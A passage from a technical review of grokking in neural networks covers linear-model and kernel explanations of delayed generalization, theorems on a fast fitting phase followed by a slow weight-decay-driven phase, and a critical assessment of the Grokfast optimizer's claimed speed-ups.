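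The outcome depends on whether the noise weights alone could classify the whole training set. They can if, once the signs of one class are flipped, the N examples, treated as random points in d noise dimensions, all lie on one side of some boundary through the origin. Wendel proved in 1962 that the probability of this equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 100 examples, it is about 2 percent with 40 noise directions, 50 percent with 50 and 98 percent with 60. In large datasets, the probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 at d/N = ½.

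Above that ratio, the useful weight and the noise weights grow without limit in a fixed proportion, so test accuracy never reaches 100 percent. Below it, the noise weights settle at finite values, while the useful weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time because a larger lead always lowers the cross-entropy loss. The useful weight therefore eventually outweighs the noise.

Just below ½, the noise weights can almost fit the training set, so they become very large before they settle. Beck and colleagues calculated the size in a simplified model with only two data points:

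final noise weight = ln(1/(1 − 2r)) ÷ (2(1 − r)).

This is 1.3 at r = 0.4, 3.8 at r = 0.49 and 6.2 at r = 0.499. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, 95 percent test accuracy requires a useful weight about 1.64 times as large as the noise weight. Because the useful weight grows only logarithmically, raising r from 0.49 to 0.499 makes the wait roughly 50 times as long.

A long delay also requires noise that is strong compared with the distance between the clouds. Otherwise the noise weights grow too slowly to fit the training set before the useful weight does. The delay grows without bound only when the noise is strong and the ratio approaches ½. Physicists call this critical slowing down. Near the point where one stable state replaces another, a system stays for a long time close to the state it is about to leave.

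Under gradient descent, test accuracy in this model starts to rise immediately instead of staying at chance. With Adam, 4,000 examples and a ratio of 0.495, it stayed near 50 percent before rising. Beck and colleagues therefore regard the difference from Power and colleagues' curves as superficial. They conjecture that grokking generally happens near critical points of this kind, though they acknowledge that they can't show this rigorously. The evidence from modular arithmetic doesn't favor their explanation over the embedding and efficiency accounts, which also imply a critical amount of data.

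### A proof for ridge regression

These calculations describe very large random datasets with far-reaching simplifications. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved for a finite training run that a model fits its data early, performs badly on new data for a long time afterwards, and finally generalizes. Their theorem covers ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. It makes these assumptions:

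- The model has more features than training examples, and the features are fixed and bounded.
- The teacher is a linear function of the same features, and the training answers contain no noise.
- The student's random initial weights are large compared with the teacher's weights.
- The number of examples is large enough for the teacher's weight norm and the desired accuracy.
- Weight decay is weak.

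With n examples, the training gradient can act in at most n directions. In all other directions the student keeps its random initial weights until weight decay removes them. Fitting therefore takes at most a time that doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, while generalizing takes at least

constant ÷ (learning rate × weight decay).

The constant grows with the logarithm of the initial weights' variance. Making weight decay weaker can thus lengthen the delay without limit.

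For random Gaussian features, Xu and colleagues give more explicit bounds. With their default settings of 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the student must fit the training set within about 1,500 steps and can't generalize before about step 12,000. Cutting the weight decay to a tenth raises the lower bound on generalization to about step 120,000. *Omnigrok* had found the same inverse relation between weight decay and generalization time in networks, and Xu and colleagues prove it in a case where the cause is clear.

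The experiments agreed with the bounds, but their target was easy. In the default setting, the teacher's outputs are so small that a student that always answered zero would have a test loss of 0.001, well below the 0.01 required to count as generalizing. The student therefore only had to lose its initial weights. The theorem also covers harder targets, given enough examples. In the tests on nonlinear networks, the function to be learned was zero, so they didn't cover harder targets.

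In Xu and colleagues' setup, as in that of Levi and colleagues, the test loss fell smoothly, without a plateau. The familiar plateau appeared when Xu and colleagues used a threshold to convert the loss into accuracy.

### Delays without weight decay

In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) found a delay caused by the bias, the constant a linear classifier adds to its weighted sum. They assumed that a boundary through the origin separates the two classes with the widest possible margin, so the ideal bias is zero. They used plain gradient descent and an exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy once the classifier's answers are right.

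The classifier finds roughly the right direction for its boundary early in training. After that, the training points closest to the boundary, called support vectors, dominate the gradient. If one class has more of them, they push the bias away from zero and shift the boundary. The bias then stays nearly constant while the other weights grow with the logarithm of time. The boundary's distance from the origin is the bias divided by the norm of those weights, so it shrinks extremely slowly.

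Vedantam and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time to generalize that is exponential in the final bias. The bound applies only if the support vectors dominate training early enough, and it subtracts a term for the remaining error in direction. In their experiments that term is far larger than the bias, so the bound doesn't predict the delays they measured. The predicted bias was accurate. When one class had about a third more support vectors than the other, the predicted bias was 0.144 and the classifier's bias reached about 0.14.

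The delay also depended on which test points the researchers chose. On ordinary test data, accuracy reached 100 percent within about 100 epochs. On points very close to the boundary, it fell to 50 percent and recovered only after 100,000 epochs or more. The researchers acknowledge that this is not grokking in its usual form. But it shows that the choice of test set, like the choice of threshold, can turn a small remaining error into a long delay.

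Gning and Dohmatob obtained a more familiar delay by giving a model two ways to fit the data. One input, the core feature, always has the same sign as the correct answer but a small size ε. The other d inputs are random noise. The model computes

output = u × v × core feature + weighted sum of the noise,

and training adjusts u, v and the noise weights. The output is linear in the inputs but not in the parameters, because u and v multiply each other. If both start small, each slows the other's growth. The noise weights face no such obstacle, so they fit much of the training set first.

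Without weight decay, and with n examples and fewer noise inputs than examples, the plateau lasts approximately

ln((1 − θ₀)δ ÷ (θ₀(1 − δ))) ÷ (2ε(1 − d/n)).

Here θ₀ is the core feature's initial contribution to the output, on a scale where 1 is a perfect solution, and δ is the contribution needed for the target test accuracy. In one setting, with 400 examples, 360 noise inputs and ε = 0.01, a test accuracy of 95 percent requires δ = 0.83. If θ₀ is 0.001, the plateau lasts about 4,250 units of time. Reducing θ₀ to 0.0001 adds only about 1,150 units, but halving ε doubles the plateau's length. The measured times depended logarithmically on θ₀, as predicted.

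As the number of noise inputs approaches the number of examples, a second delay appears. The model can almost fully learn the core feature while its noise weights are still large enough to cause errors on test examples. It then learns the right feature and generalizes at different times, which a plot of accuracy can't show.

### One phenomenon or several

One reading of these results is that grokking needs no special mechanism. Training reduces some errors faster than others, the errors that shrink slowly matter more on new data, and a threshold makes their disappearance look sudden. Miller and colleagues found delayed generalization in their own linear model at about the same time, and they argue that a theory of grokking must also apply outside neural networks. Xu and colleagues likewise regard grokking as a consequence of particular training conditions, not an inherent failure of deep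 learning.

However, the slow step differs even among the simple models. In ridge regression, generalization happens only after weight decay removes the initial weights, so stronger decay shortens the delay. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, generalization happens only after a small product grows. Weight decay slows this growth, so stronger decay lengthens the delay and eventually prevents generalization. Two similar learning curves would therefore respond in opposite ways to stronger weight decay, which favours a second reading, that delayed generalization is one pattern with several causes.

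Modular arithmetic poses a difficulty that doesn't arise in these models. A linear model can't solve modular addition if the numbers enter as arbitrary symbols. To add a and b, it scores each answer c by summing one weight for the pair (a, c) and another for the pair (b, c). The scores of the correct answers, added up over the whole table, include every weight exactly once, and so do the scores of the answers that are one too high. The two totals are equal, so the correct answers can't all have the higher score. The model therefore needs suitable features from the start, or its features have to change before a linear fit can work. Gromov had already pointed out that models with fixed random features, including infinitely wide networks in lazy training, don't grok modular functions.

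Better evidence comes from an experiment that removed slow error correction altogether. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used kernel machines, which predict answers from the similarity between inputs. Their algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine, repeats three steps:

1. It solves for a kernel machine that fits the training set exactly.
2. It measures which combinations of input values most affect the predictions.
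3. It strengthens those combinations in the input and starts again.

The training loss is therefore zero in every round, and no optimizer is gradually reducing it. On four arithmetic operations modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly moved for the first eight rounds. Then accuracy rose quickly to 100 percent as test loss dropped. An accuracy threshold can't explain this, because the test loss changed sharply too. Averaging over the 61 outputs didn't hide gradual progress either, since the loss on the correct output alone followed the same course.

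The features changed gradually from the beginning. The matrix that describes them developed a repeating pattern in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place, as one would expect for numbers that wrap around. (For multiplication and division, the pattern appears after the numbers are reordered.) When Mallinar and colleagues gave ordinary kernel machines random features with this pattern, the machines learned modular arithmetic easily, without repeated rounds.

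So feature learning alone can produce the late jump in modular arithmetic, and the explanation by Levi and colleagues doesn't cover this case. Mallinar and colleagues also found the same pattern in neural networks that had grokked. But each round of their algorithm fits the data completely instead of taking a single training step, so the experiment can't explain why a network trained by gradient descent takes thousands of steps to form those features.

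## Theorems on a fast fitting phase and a slow second phase, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023, Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that a late change from lazy to rich training occurs in a broad class of networks, and calculated when it happens. Kumar and colleagues had attributed grokking to such a change a month earlier. The proof connects the lazy-to-rich account with the weight-norm account. Large initial weights keep a network lazy, and weight decay shrinks them until the network can no longer fit its data without changing its features.

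The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is a constant of the network. Mathematicians call such a network homogeneous. Its output must also vary smoothly with the weights.
- The initial weights are α times a fixed list of numbers, α is very large, and the initial output is zero.
- The weight decay λ is small but not zero.
- The initial features are good enough to fit the training set.
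- Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero.

At first, weight decay shrinks all the weights in proportion while their direction barely changes:

weights at time t ≈ αe^(−λt) × initial direction.

In a homogeneous network, a small change in direction then shifts the output by an amount proportional to (αe^(−λt))^L. With L = 2 and α = 100, this multiplier starts at 10,000, so tiny changes are enough to fit the data. It falls to 1 at

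t = ln(α) ÷ λ,

which is about 4,600 units of time if λ = 0.001. From then on, fitting the data takes a large change in direction, and the features have to change with it.

Until shortly before this time, the network makes the same predictions as a kernel method with the initial features. Shortly after it, the network reaches weights that meet the first-order conditions for the largest margin (in classification) or the smallest norm (with squared error). Those conditions are necessary for the best solution but don't guarantee it. The change is also provably sharp. If α is large enough, the network is still at the lazy solution 1% before ln(α)/λ and has reached the other solution by 1% after it, and the same holds for any smaller percentage with a larger α. Earlier proofs of a sharp rise covered only linear models.

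In one experiment by Lyu and colleagues, each input has 100,000 values, all 1 or −1, and the answer is the majority vote of three of them, some with their signs reversed. The model computes the sum of (uₖ² − vₖ²)xₖ over all the values, where xₖ is the kth value and uₖ and vₖ are learned. The lazy solution spreads its weight over all the values and, by standard bounds, needs on the order of 3 × 100,000 training examples. The later solution favours a few values and needs on the order of 3² × ln(100,000), or about 100. Trained on 256 examples, the model fitted them quickly but failed on new ones for a long time before its accuracy on them jumped to 100 percent.

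Another example is filling in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5 percent of its entries. From the researchers' starting point, a lazy model adjusts each entry separately, so it leaves the unseen entries at zero. The later solution uses the fact that the rows are all multiples of one another. The training loss reached its minimum after about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million.

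A two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent on 40 percent of the addition table modulo 97 reached perfect training accuracy within a million steps and generalized at about ten million. Larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed generalization, as the formula predicts.

The proof also implies that the Goldilocks zone in *Omnigrok* must come from the path that training takes, rather than from what a network of a given norm can compute. Halving every weight of a homogeneous network divides all its logits by the same factor, so its answers stay the same. Networks of every norm can therefore give the same answers.

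### Why fixed features fail on modular addition

The theorem doesn't explain why the lazy solution should fail on modular addition. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), by Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and colleagues, attributes the failure to the task's symmetry.

A network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols and starts from random weights learns equally well whatever the symbols are called. Shuffling the names of the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers, each separately, therefore makes an addition table no harder or easier to learn. A lazy network, which behaves like a kernel method, can learn addition only if it can learn all the shuffled tables equally well. But with n training examples, a kernel method can only combine n functions, one for each example, and its kernel is the same for every table. Those functions can't fit so many different tables unless n is comparable to the number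 of entries in the whole table.

Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, for some constant C, a lazy network trained on fewer than Cp² of the p² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of a model that always answers zero. The share of the table that a lazy network needs therefore doesn't fall as p grows. They also proved that if a network with squared neurons and squared error is wide enough, its initial kernel can fit the training set perfectly. Together, these results predict memorization without generalization. They don't cover kernels that depend on the training data, such as the one that let the Recursive Feature Machine of Mallinar and colleagues learn modular arithmetic.

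This theorem is about squared error, but grokking plots usually show accuracy. A model can have a large squared error and still give the correct answer the highest score, so the theorem doesn't imply low test accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues left a proof for accuracy open.

For networks that do change their features, they limited the largest absolute weight instead of the weight norm, because earlier work had linked the largest weight to Adam and AdamW. A network whose margin is large enough relative to its largest weight generalizes from about p^(5/3) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 22 percent of the table for p = 97 and 10 percent for p = 1,000, though the constants are unknown, so these percentages show only the trend. For large p, there must still be a range of training-set sizes at which lazy training fails and a network with suitable features succeeds. A network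 that starts lazy can grok in that range.

The researchers didn't prove that gradient descent finds such weights, but it did in their experiments with squared error and a tiny penalty on the largest weight. In those experiments, the largest weight didn't grow with p.

### Sliding along the zero-loss set

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) needed neither large initial weights nor a homogeneous network for their proof in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. They studied the equation

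dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss, as the weight decay λ goes to zero. Over any fixed stretch of time, such weak decay hardly matters, and the weights follow ordinary training to a set of minima, typically the zero-loss set. There the gradient vanishes and weight decay takes over. It pulls the weights straight towards zero, but when they leave the set, the gradient returns and pushes them back. Only the part of the pull that runs along the set can move them. They therefore slide along it by the steepest route to a smaller norm, on a time scale of 1/λ. Mathematicians call steepest descent within a curved surface a Riemannian gradient flow.

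A model with two weights shows how this works. Its output is u × v and the target is 1, so the zero-loss set is the curve uv = 1. Suppose the fitting phase ends at u = 4 and v = 0.25. With the loss ½(uv − 1)²,

du/dt = −v(uv − 1) − λu and
dv/dt = −u(uv − 1) − λv.

Multiplying the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v, then subtracting, cancels the terms that come from the loss:

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2λ(u² − v²).

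The difference between the squares starts at 15.94 and decays exactly as e^(−2λt). It reaches 0.1 after ln(159.4)/(2λ), or about 2.5/λ. When λ is very small, the weights stay on the curve and take these values:

| Time × λ | u | v | Squared weight norm | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.06 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.19 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.94 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.21 | 0.82 | 2.15 | 1 |
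| 2.5 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 1 |

The squared norm falls to an eighth of its initial value, but the output never changes. With a single pair of weights, this decrease therefore can't improve generalization.

Suppose a model has many pairs of weights and its output is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + …, so that input k has the effective weight wₖ = uₖvₖ. For a given wₖ, uₖ² + vₖ² is smallest when uₖ and vₖ have the same absolute value, and it then equals 2|wₖ|. Minimizing the squared norm of all the pairs therefore minimizes the sum of the absolute effective weights.

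The effective weights (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0) both fit a training example with inputs 2 and 1 and answer 2. The first solution has the smaller sum of squares, 0.8 against 1, so weight decay in an ordinary linear model would lead to it. The second solution, which ignores the second input, has the smaller sum of absolute values, 1 against 1.2, so the slide along the zero-loss set favours it. A sum of squares penalizes small weights very little, while a sum of absolute values penalizes them in proportion to their size. With thousands of inputs, the bias towards a small sum of absolute values leads to sparse solutions, which use only a few of the inputs.

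For matrices, the corresponding preference is for low rank. Boursier and colleagues trained a model on half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3. The model fitted those entries by about time 1. From about time 100, all but three of its singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns, began to decay, and by time 10,000 it had recovered the original matrix. However, the proof excludes points where the model's weight matrices lose rank, and the low-rank solution is such a point, so the theory describes how the model approaches this solution better than how it reaches it.

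### The same slide on modular addition

Tiberiu Musat independently reached a similar result in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025). Near the zero-loss set, the gradient of the training loss is almost perpendicular to the set, so the loss keeps the network close to the set without moving it along the set. The proof assumes squared error, a smooth network, very weak weight decay and at least as many parameters as output values to fit. In small networks learning modular addition, the weight changes matched the predicted direction most closely while test performance was rising.

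Musat also separated the slow phase from the fitting phase completely. For a two-layer network, he assumed that the second layer always has the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. The first layer then minimizes

squared norm of the first layer + squared norm of that best second layer.

The first layer is therefore pushed toward features that let the second layer produce the answers with small weights. Musat simulated these dynamics for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden neurons and 70 percent of the distinct pairs used for training. The training loss was zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000, by which point the embeddings had formed circles of equal size. *Omnigrok* had described a similar pressure in the toy addition model.

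A steady change can still produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Pracher and colleagues suggest that the rise is steep if the correct logits of many test examples exceed the incorrect ones at about the same strength of the underlying features.

### When a smaller norm is worse

None of the theorems about the slow second phase guarantees better test results. Boursier and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the common observation that solutions with small norms generalize better.

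In Musat's simplest example, whether the slow phase helps depends on the task. A model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ learns from a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2. Its weights start at (−1, 1) and first reach (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moves them to (1, 1), and the model can add any two numbers. But the training example also fits the rule "double the second number". If that were the task, the slow phase would have replaced the correct solution, (0, 2), with a wrong one.

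Lyu and colleagues produced this reversal and called it misgrokking. They used the model from the majority-vote task but separated the two classes by a wide gap in a random direction, so the correct rule depended on many inputs. With 32 training examples, the lazy solution reached 100 percent test accuracy. The model later moved to a sparser solution, and its test accuracy fell to nearly 50 percent.

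Bertolotti and Cazzola count Musat's result as support for the explanation in *Omnigrok*. The result supports a role for weight decay after memorization, but it gives no reason to expect one range of norms to be good for every task. Generalization depends on whether the smallest-norm solution in a given network matches the rule behind the data.

### Why the new features are waves

Yuandong Tian worked out which features the slow phase should produce for modular addition. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) analyzes the gradient that reaches the hidden layer of a two-layer network trained with squared error. At first this gradient is mostly noise, because the output weights are random. The output layer then learns to fit the training answers from the hidden layer's random features. Weight decay leaves a small error, as in the theory of Pracher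 and colleagues. This error produces a weak gradient in the hidden layer that is proportional to the weight decay and carries information about the answers.

Tian showed that each hidden neuron then changes independently of the others, so as to increase a quantity he calls its energy:

E(w) = ½|Yᵀσ(Xw)|².

Here X contains the training inputs, Y the correct answers with their average subtracted, w the neuron's input weights and σ its response. The energy is high if the neuron's output alone is very informative about the correct answer. Tian proved that every local maximum of the energy is a wave with a single frequency if the neurons square their input, the addition table is complete and the modulus is odd. Morwani and colleagues had shown in their margin theorem that waves are optimal in a finished network. Tian's result explains how a network that has just fitted its data with random features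 could arrive at them.

Once some neurons have learned their waves, similar neurons start to push each other apart, and the gradient concentrates on the frequencies that are still missing.

The maxima remain on an incomplete table if it contains on the order of M log M examples, where M is the modulus. The share of the table needed falls as M grows, and the threshold in Tian's experiments followed this trend. With too little data, a neuron can end at a maximum that only memorizes. This fits Varma and colleagues' finding that a network can lose a rule it has learned when it continues training on a smaller dataset.

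Near the threshold, the learning rate can determine whether the network generalizes or memorizes. With 20 percent of the table modulo 127, training with Adam produced waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but a memorizing solution at 0.005. The memorizing solution had the higher energy, so a neuron with higher energy doesn't necessarily help the network generalize.

### Training without weight decay, and transformers

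In Tian's runs on addition modulo 71, averaged over 15 seeds, networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues got a network to generalize without it, because lowering the cross-entropy loss eventually increases the margin. But test accuracy rose from near zero to 100 percent between times of about 10^100 and 10^10,000. Plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate would never reach such times, so they divided the learning rate by the loss to keep the steps from shrinking with the gradient. Adam also compensates for shrinking gradients, which may be why some runs without weight decay generalize within a million steps, but the theorem doesn't cover Adam.

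Boursier and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. But networks trained with squared error by Gromov and by Kumar and colleagues had already generalized late without weight decay. Their training loss was still falling when they generalized, so they hadn't yet reached the zero-loss set. Their delays belong to the theorem's fast phase, and the theorem doesn't specify how long that phase lasts.

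Tian's explanation for these cases is that the hidden layer briefly receives the same informative gradient, even without weight decay, before the output layer has finished fitting the data. If fitting takes long enough, or the initial learning rate is high enough, useful features can form during that time. In a related experiment that supports this explanation, features formed faster when the output weights started at zero, which removes the initial noise from this gradient. The speedup was up to tenfold in deeper networks with little data. But Tian didn't derive the delays that Gromov and Kumar's group had measured.

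Most grokking experiments use transformers, which don't satisfy several of the theorems' assumptions. Biases, normalization and standard attention generally break homogeneity. Under cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero at finite weights, so there is no zero-loss set for the weights to move along. The theorem by Lyu and colleagues covers cross-entropy because it concerns the direction of the weights. This focus on direction also makes the theorem easier to reconcile with later experiments by Truong, Doan and colleagues, in which networks grokked while their weight norm stayed constant.

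Lyu, Boursier and Musat all assume gradient flow, under which weight decay favours a small weight norm. The work that Mohamadi and colleagues cite indicates that AdamW instead limits the largest single weight. Limiting the norm and limiting the largest weight can lead to different solutions, so a network trained with AdamW that fits its data quickly and then drifts slowly, as the theorems describe, may not be drifting towards the solution with the smallest norm.

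## Amplifying slow gradients: the optimizer account of 2024

The theorems divide training into a fast fitting phase and a slow second phase, so an optimizer that speeds up the second phase should shorten the grokking delay. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) built such an optimizer in *Grokfast*. They treated each parameter's gradients over training as a signal, which a Fourier transform can split into fast and slow components. Because the training loss falls long before the test loss, they inferred that the fast components drive memorization and the slow ones drive generalization. If so, amplifying the slow components should make a network generalize sooner.

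### The filter

The method keeps a running average μ of each parameter's gradients and adds a multiple of it to each new gradient g:

μ ← αμ + (1 − α)g
filtered gradient = g + λμ.

The optimizer then uses the filtered gradient in place of g. The averaging factor α sets how far back the average reaches, and λ is the multiplier. Typical values are α = 0.98 and λ = 2.

With these values, a gradient that is always 1 has an average of 1, so the filter turns it into 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. If the gradient flips between 1 and −1 at every step, the average flips too, but its size is only 0.02 ÷ 1.98, or about 0.01. The filtered gradient then has a size of 1.02. The same formula gives the effect on other signals:

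| Gradient | Size after filtering |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.00 times |
| Wave that repeats every 1,000 steps | 2.88 times |
| Wave that repeats every 100 steps | 1.34 times |
| Random noise, independent at each step | 1.06 times |
| Sign flips at every step | 1.02 times |

A second version adds a multiple of the plain average of the last 100 gradients. It has to store all 100, which raised the time per step from 0.15 to 0.37 seconds. The running average adds almost no time.

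### Experiments on four kinds of data

The main task was multiplication modulo 97, using a transformer and settings close to those of Power and colleagues. Without a filter or weight decay, the network reached 95 percent test accuracy after 39,890 steps. Adding five times the 100-step average gradient cut this to 2,940 steps. Switching the filter on only at step 500, once the network had fitted its training data, cut it further to 1,920 steps.

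Lee and colleagues obtained their best results by combining the filter with weight decay. The other three tasks came from *Omnigrok* and used small training sets and enlarged initial weights.

| Task | Filter | Weight decay with filter | Unfiltered run | Filtered run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 100-step average, λ = 5 | 0.01 | 39,890 steps | 790 steps |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | α = 0.98, λ = 2 | 0.005 | 39,890 steps | 910 steps |
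| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | α = 0.8, λ = 0.1 | 2 | 44,022 steps | 2,001 steps |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | α = 0.98, λ = 2 | 10 | 84% best test accuracy | 90% |
| Molecules (QM9) | α = 0.9, λ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.0066 lowest test loss | 0.0035 |

Lee and colleagues give 95 percent test accuracy as the target for MNIST too, but the filtered network ended at 91.2 percent, so the actual target must have been lower.

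### What the factor of 50 compares

The headline claim of a more than fiftyfold speed-up comes from the first row, where the number of steps fell from 39,890 to 790, a factor of about 50.5. Running time fell by a factor of 20.5, because each step with the 100-step average takes longer. The version with the running average was about 44 times faster in both steps and running time.

These factors come from comparing a run with both the filter and weight decay to a run with neither. The filter alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of 13.6 and the running time by a factor of about 5.5. Adding weight decay reduced the steps by a further factor of 3.7. Lee and colleagues also tried a weight decay of 0.01 without the filter and found training unstable, but they did not compare the filter with a well-chosen weight decay.

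A weight decay of 0.01 has a stronger effect here than its size suggests. In the instructions published with their code, Lee and colleagues apply it through Adam rather than AdamW, so once the training gradients have almost vanished, even a small pull towards zero can produce steps of nearly full size.

The filter probably contributed even less to the MNIST result. With λ = 0.1, it enlarges a constant gradient by only 10 percent, which can hardly make a network generalize 22 times sooner. The published commands also raise weight decay to 2 for the filtered run but keep the default settings for the baseline. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) repeated the MNIST test with ten random seeds and the same weight decay with and without the filter. The filter reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.08 with squared error and didn't help with cross-entropy.

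On arithmetic, the LessWrong post *a simple method for accelerating grokking* points out the missing weight decay in the baseline. Its author's own network, trained with weight decay and no filter, needed only about 2,000 steps. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, gave every method the same small weight decay and counted the steps to 95 percent test accuracy:

| Task modulo 97 | No filter | 100-step average | Running average |
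|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 |
| a − b | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 |
| a × b | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 |
| a² − b | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 |

The filter roughly tripled the speed on subtraction but made little difference on multiplication (the original task) and none on addition. On a harder task with five numbers, the 100-step version succeeded within a million steps, while ordinary training and the running average did not.

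Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, found no statistically significant speed-up in any of five tests with ten seeds each. The largest gain was on sparse parity, where the average time fell from 2,000 to 1,629 epochs. In *How to Tame Grokking* (2026), the filter beat its baseline, but its best setting took about 372,000 steps on average, against about 27,000 for tuned weight decay alone. Most of these comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, who had little reason to tune the filter as carefully as their own. Even so, the comparisons consistently show a much smaller benefit once the baseline has suitable weight decay.

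A weight penalty can also replace the filter. In *Delayed Compression*, vuciv let networks reach 99 percent training accuracy and then added a penalty on the squared weights. With both methods tuned, the penalty took 720 steps on addition and the filter took 1,300, while both took 710 on multiplication. On division, the penalty took 980 steps, and the filter didn't reach the target within the 2,000-step limit.

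### Whether slow gradients cause generalization

The 13.6-fold speed-up without weight decay is still unexplained. Lee and colleagues take it as support for their view that fast and slow gradients play different roles, but the filter would also speed up grokking if the network simply moved too slowly in directions where the gradient keeps the same sign.

In the two-direction linear model of Levi and colleagues, the filter would almost triple the gradient in the slow direction and cut the delay to about a third. This gradient comes from the part of the ordinary error that training corrects last, and it carries no special information about generalization.

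Under Adam, the filter's effect depends on how noisy the gradients are. If every gradient were constant, the filter would triple them all and Adam would cancel the change. When a weak constant gradient is mixed with much stronger random noise, the filter triples the constant part but enlarges the noise by only 6 percent, so the average step in the constant direction grows by a factor of about 3 ÷ 1.06, or 2.8. For the 100-step version with λ = 5, the factor is about 5.2.

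That is less than the measured 13.6, so larger steps may not be the whole explanation. But the learning-rate tests by Truong and colleagues showed that grokking time needn't be proportional to step size.

The claim that fast gradients drive memorization is harder to defend. On the multiplication task, most of the fast variation probably comes from the random choice of batches. Training uses half the table in batches of 512, so the 100-step window covers about 11 passes through the data, and the average gradient over the window is close to the gradient on the whole training set. Yet Nanda and colleagues trained networks without batch noise, and those networks also memorized before they generalized.

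Lee and colleagues also tried giving the optimizer only the 100-step average, and the network didn't converge. They concluded that training needs both the current gradient and the average. The delay in the average may be the cause. Its gradients are about 50 steps old on average, so it can keep pushing the weights in the same direction after the current gradient has reversed.

They also argued that the filter leads to a different solution, about 16 times closer to the initial weights. The figures make sense as squared distances, which would make the solution about four times closer, but not as ordinary distances, because the direct distance from the initial to the final weights is greater than the sum of the distances for the two stages of training. The unfiltered network had also trained for 300,000 steps without weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

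### Ordinary momentum

Momentum, a standard part of many optimizers, also favours gradients that persist. With a momentum factor of 0.9, gradient descent eventually takes steps ten times as large as it would without momentum if the gradient is constant, but only about half as large if the gradient flips sign at every step. Grokfast differs by keeping the current gradient at full strength and acting before the optimizer does its own averaging. Lee and colleagues proved that for gradient descent with momentum, filtering the gradients is equivalent to filtering the steps. The proof doesn't cover Adam, whose scaling isn't linear.

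Adam usually averages gradients over about ten steps. A longer average would smooth the steps but, unlike the filter, wouldn't enlarge the average step in a constant direction. A higher learning rate would enlarge both that average step and the random part of each step. The most informative control would therefore be training without the filter at a range of learning rates. The programmer who wrote *Grokfast* on PyPI, an independent implementation, also wondered why the paper had no comparison with NAdam, a version of Adam with a different form of momentum. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024), which treats Grokfast as one of several methods that reuse old gradients, cites work linking higher momentum to a higher effective learning rate.

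Other methods shorten the delay without isolating slow gradients. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses only the current gradient and makes training advance at the same speed along all its main directions. Its update weakens many of the components that Grokfast weakens. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) removes a part of the gradient that only enlarges the logits, and in one setting this beat tuned weight decay. Slow gradients may still have a special role, but both results show that faster grokking is weak evidence for it.

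### Changing the effective learning rate

Clare Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested step size more directly in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025). A step of a given length changes a network less if its weights are large. They therefore used the effective learning rate, which is

learning rate ÷ weight norm for Adam, and
learning rate ÷ (weight norm)² for gradient descent.

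Doubling the weight norm halves the effective learning rate under Adam and quarters it under gradient descent. These relationships are exact only if multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the network's output unchanged, and they are approximate for other networks.

Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 percent of the addition table modulo 117 for a million steps, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Almost all the networks fitted their training data within about 1,000 steps. Networks whose weight norm could change freely needed strong weight decay to generalize reliably. In the other runs, the researchers periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm, and the networks generalized quickly across random seeds. The researchers believe weight decay helps mainly by keeping the effective learning rate high enough for the features to change.

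They could also choose when grokking happened. For up to several hundred thousand steps, they kept the learning rate too low for grokking, then raised it. When the rate peaked at 0.01, the features changed and test accuracy rose soon afterwards, but neither happened when it peaked at 0.001. This is better evidence about the cause than the Grokfast experiments, because the researchers changed the learning rate within a run and generalization followed.

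A high effective learning rate did not always lead to generalization. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization, the networks with rescaled weights stopped generalizing. The normalization made the inputs to the attention layer too large, so attention concentrated on too few positions and became hard to train. Applying weight decay to the normalization's scale parameters restored grokking. Parameter size can thus affect generalization for reasons other than the effective learning rate, and a network can change its features without finding ones that generalize.

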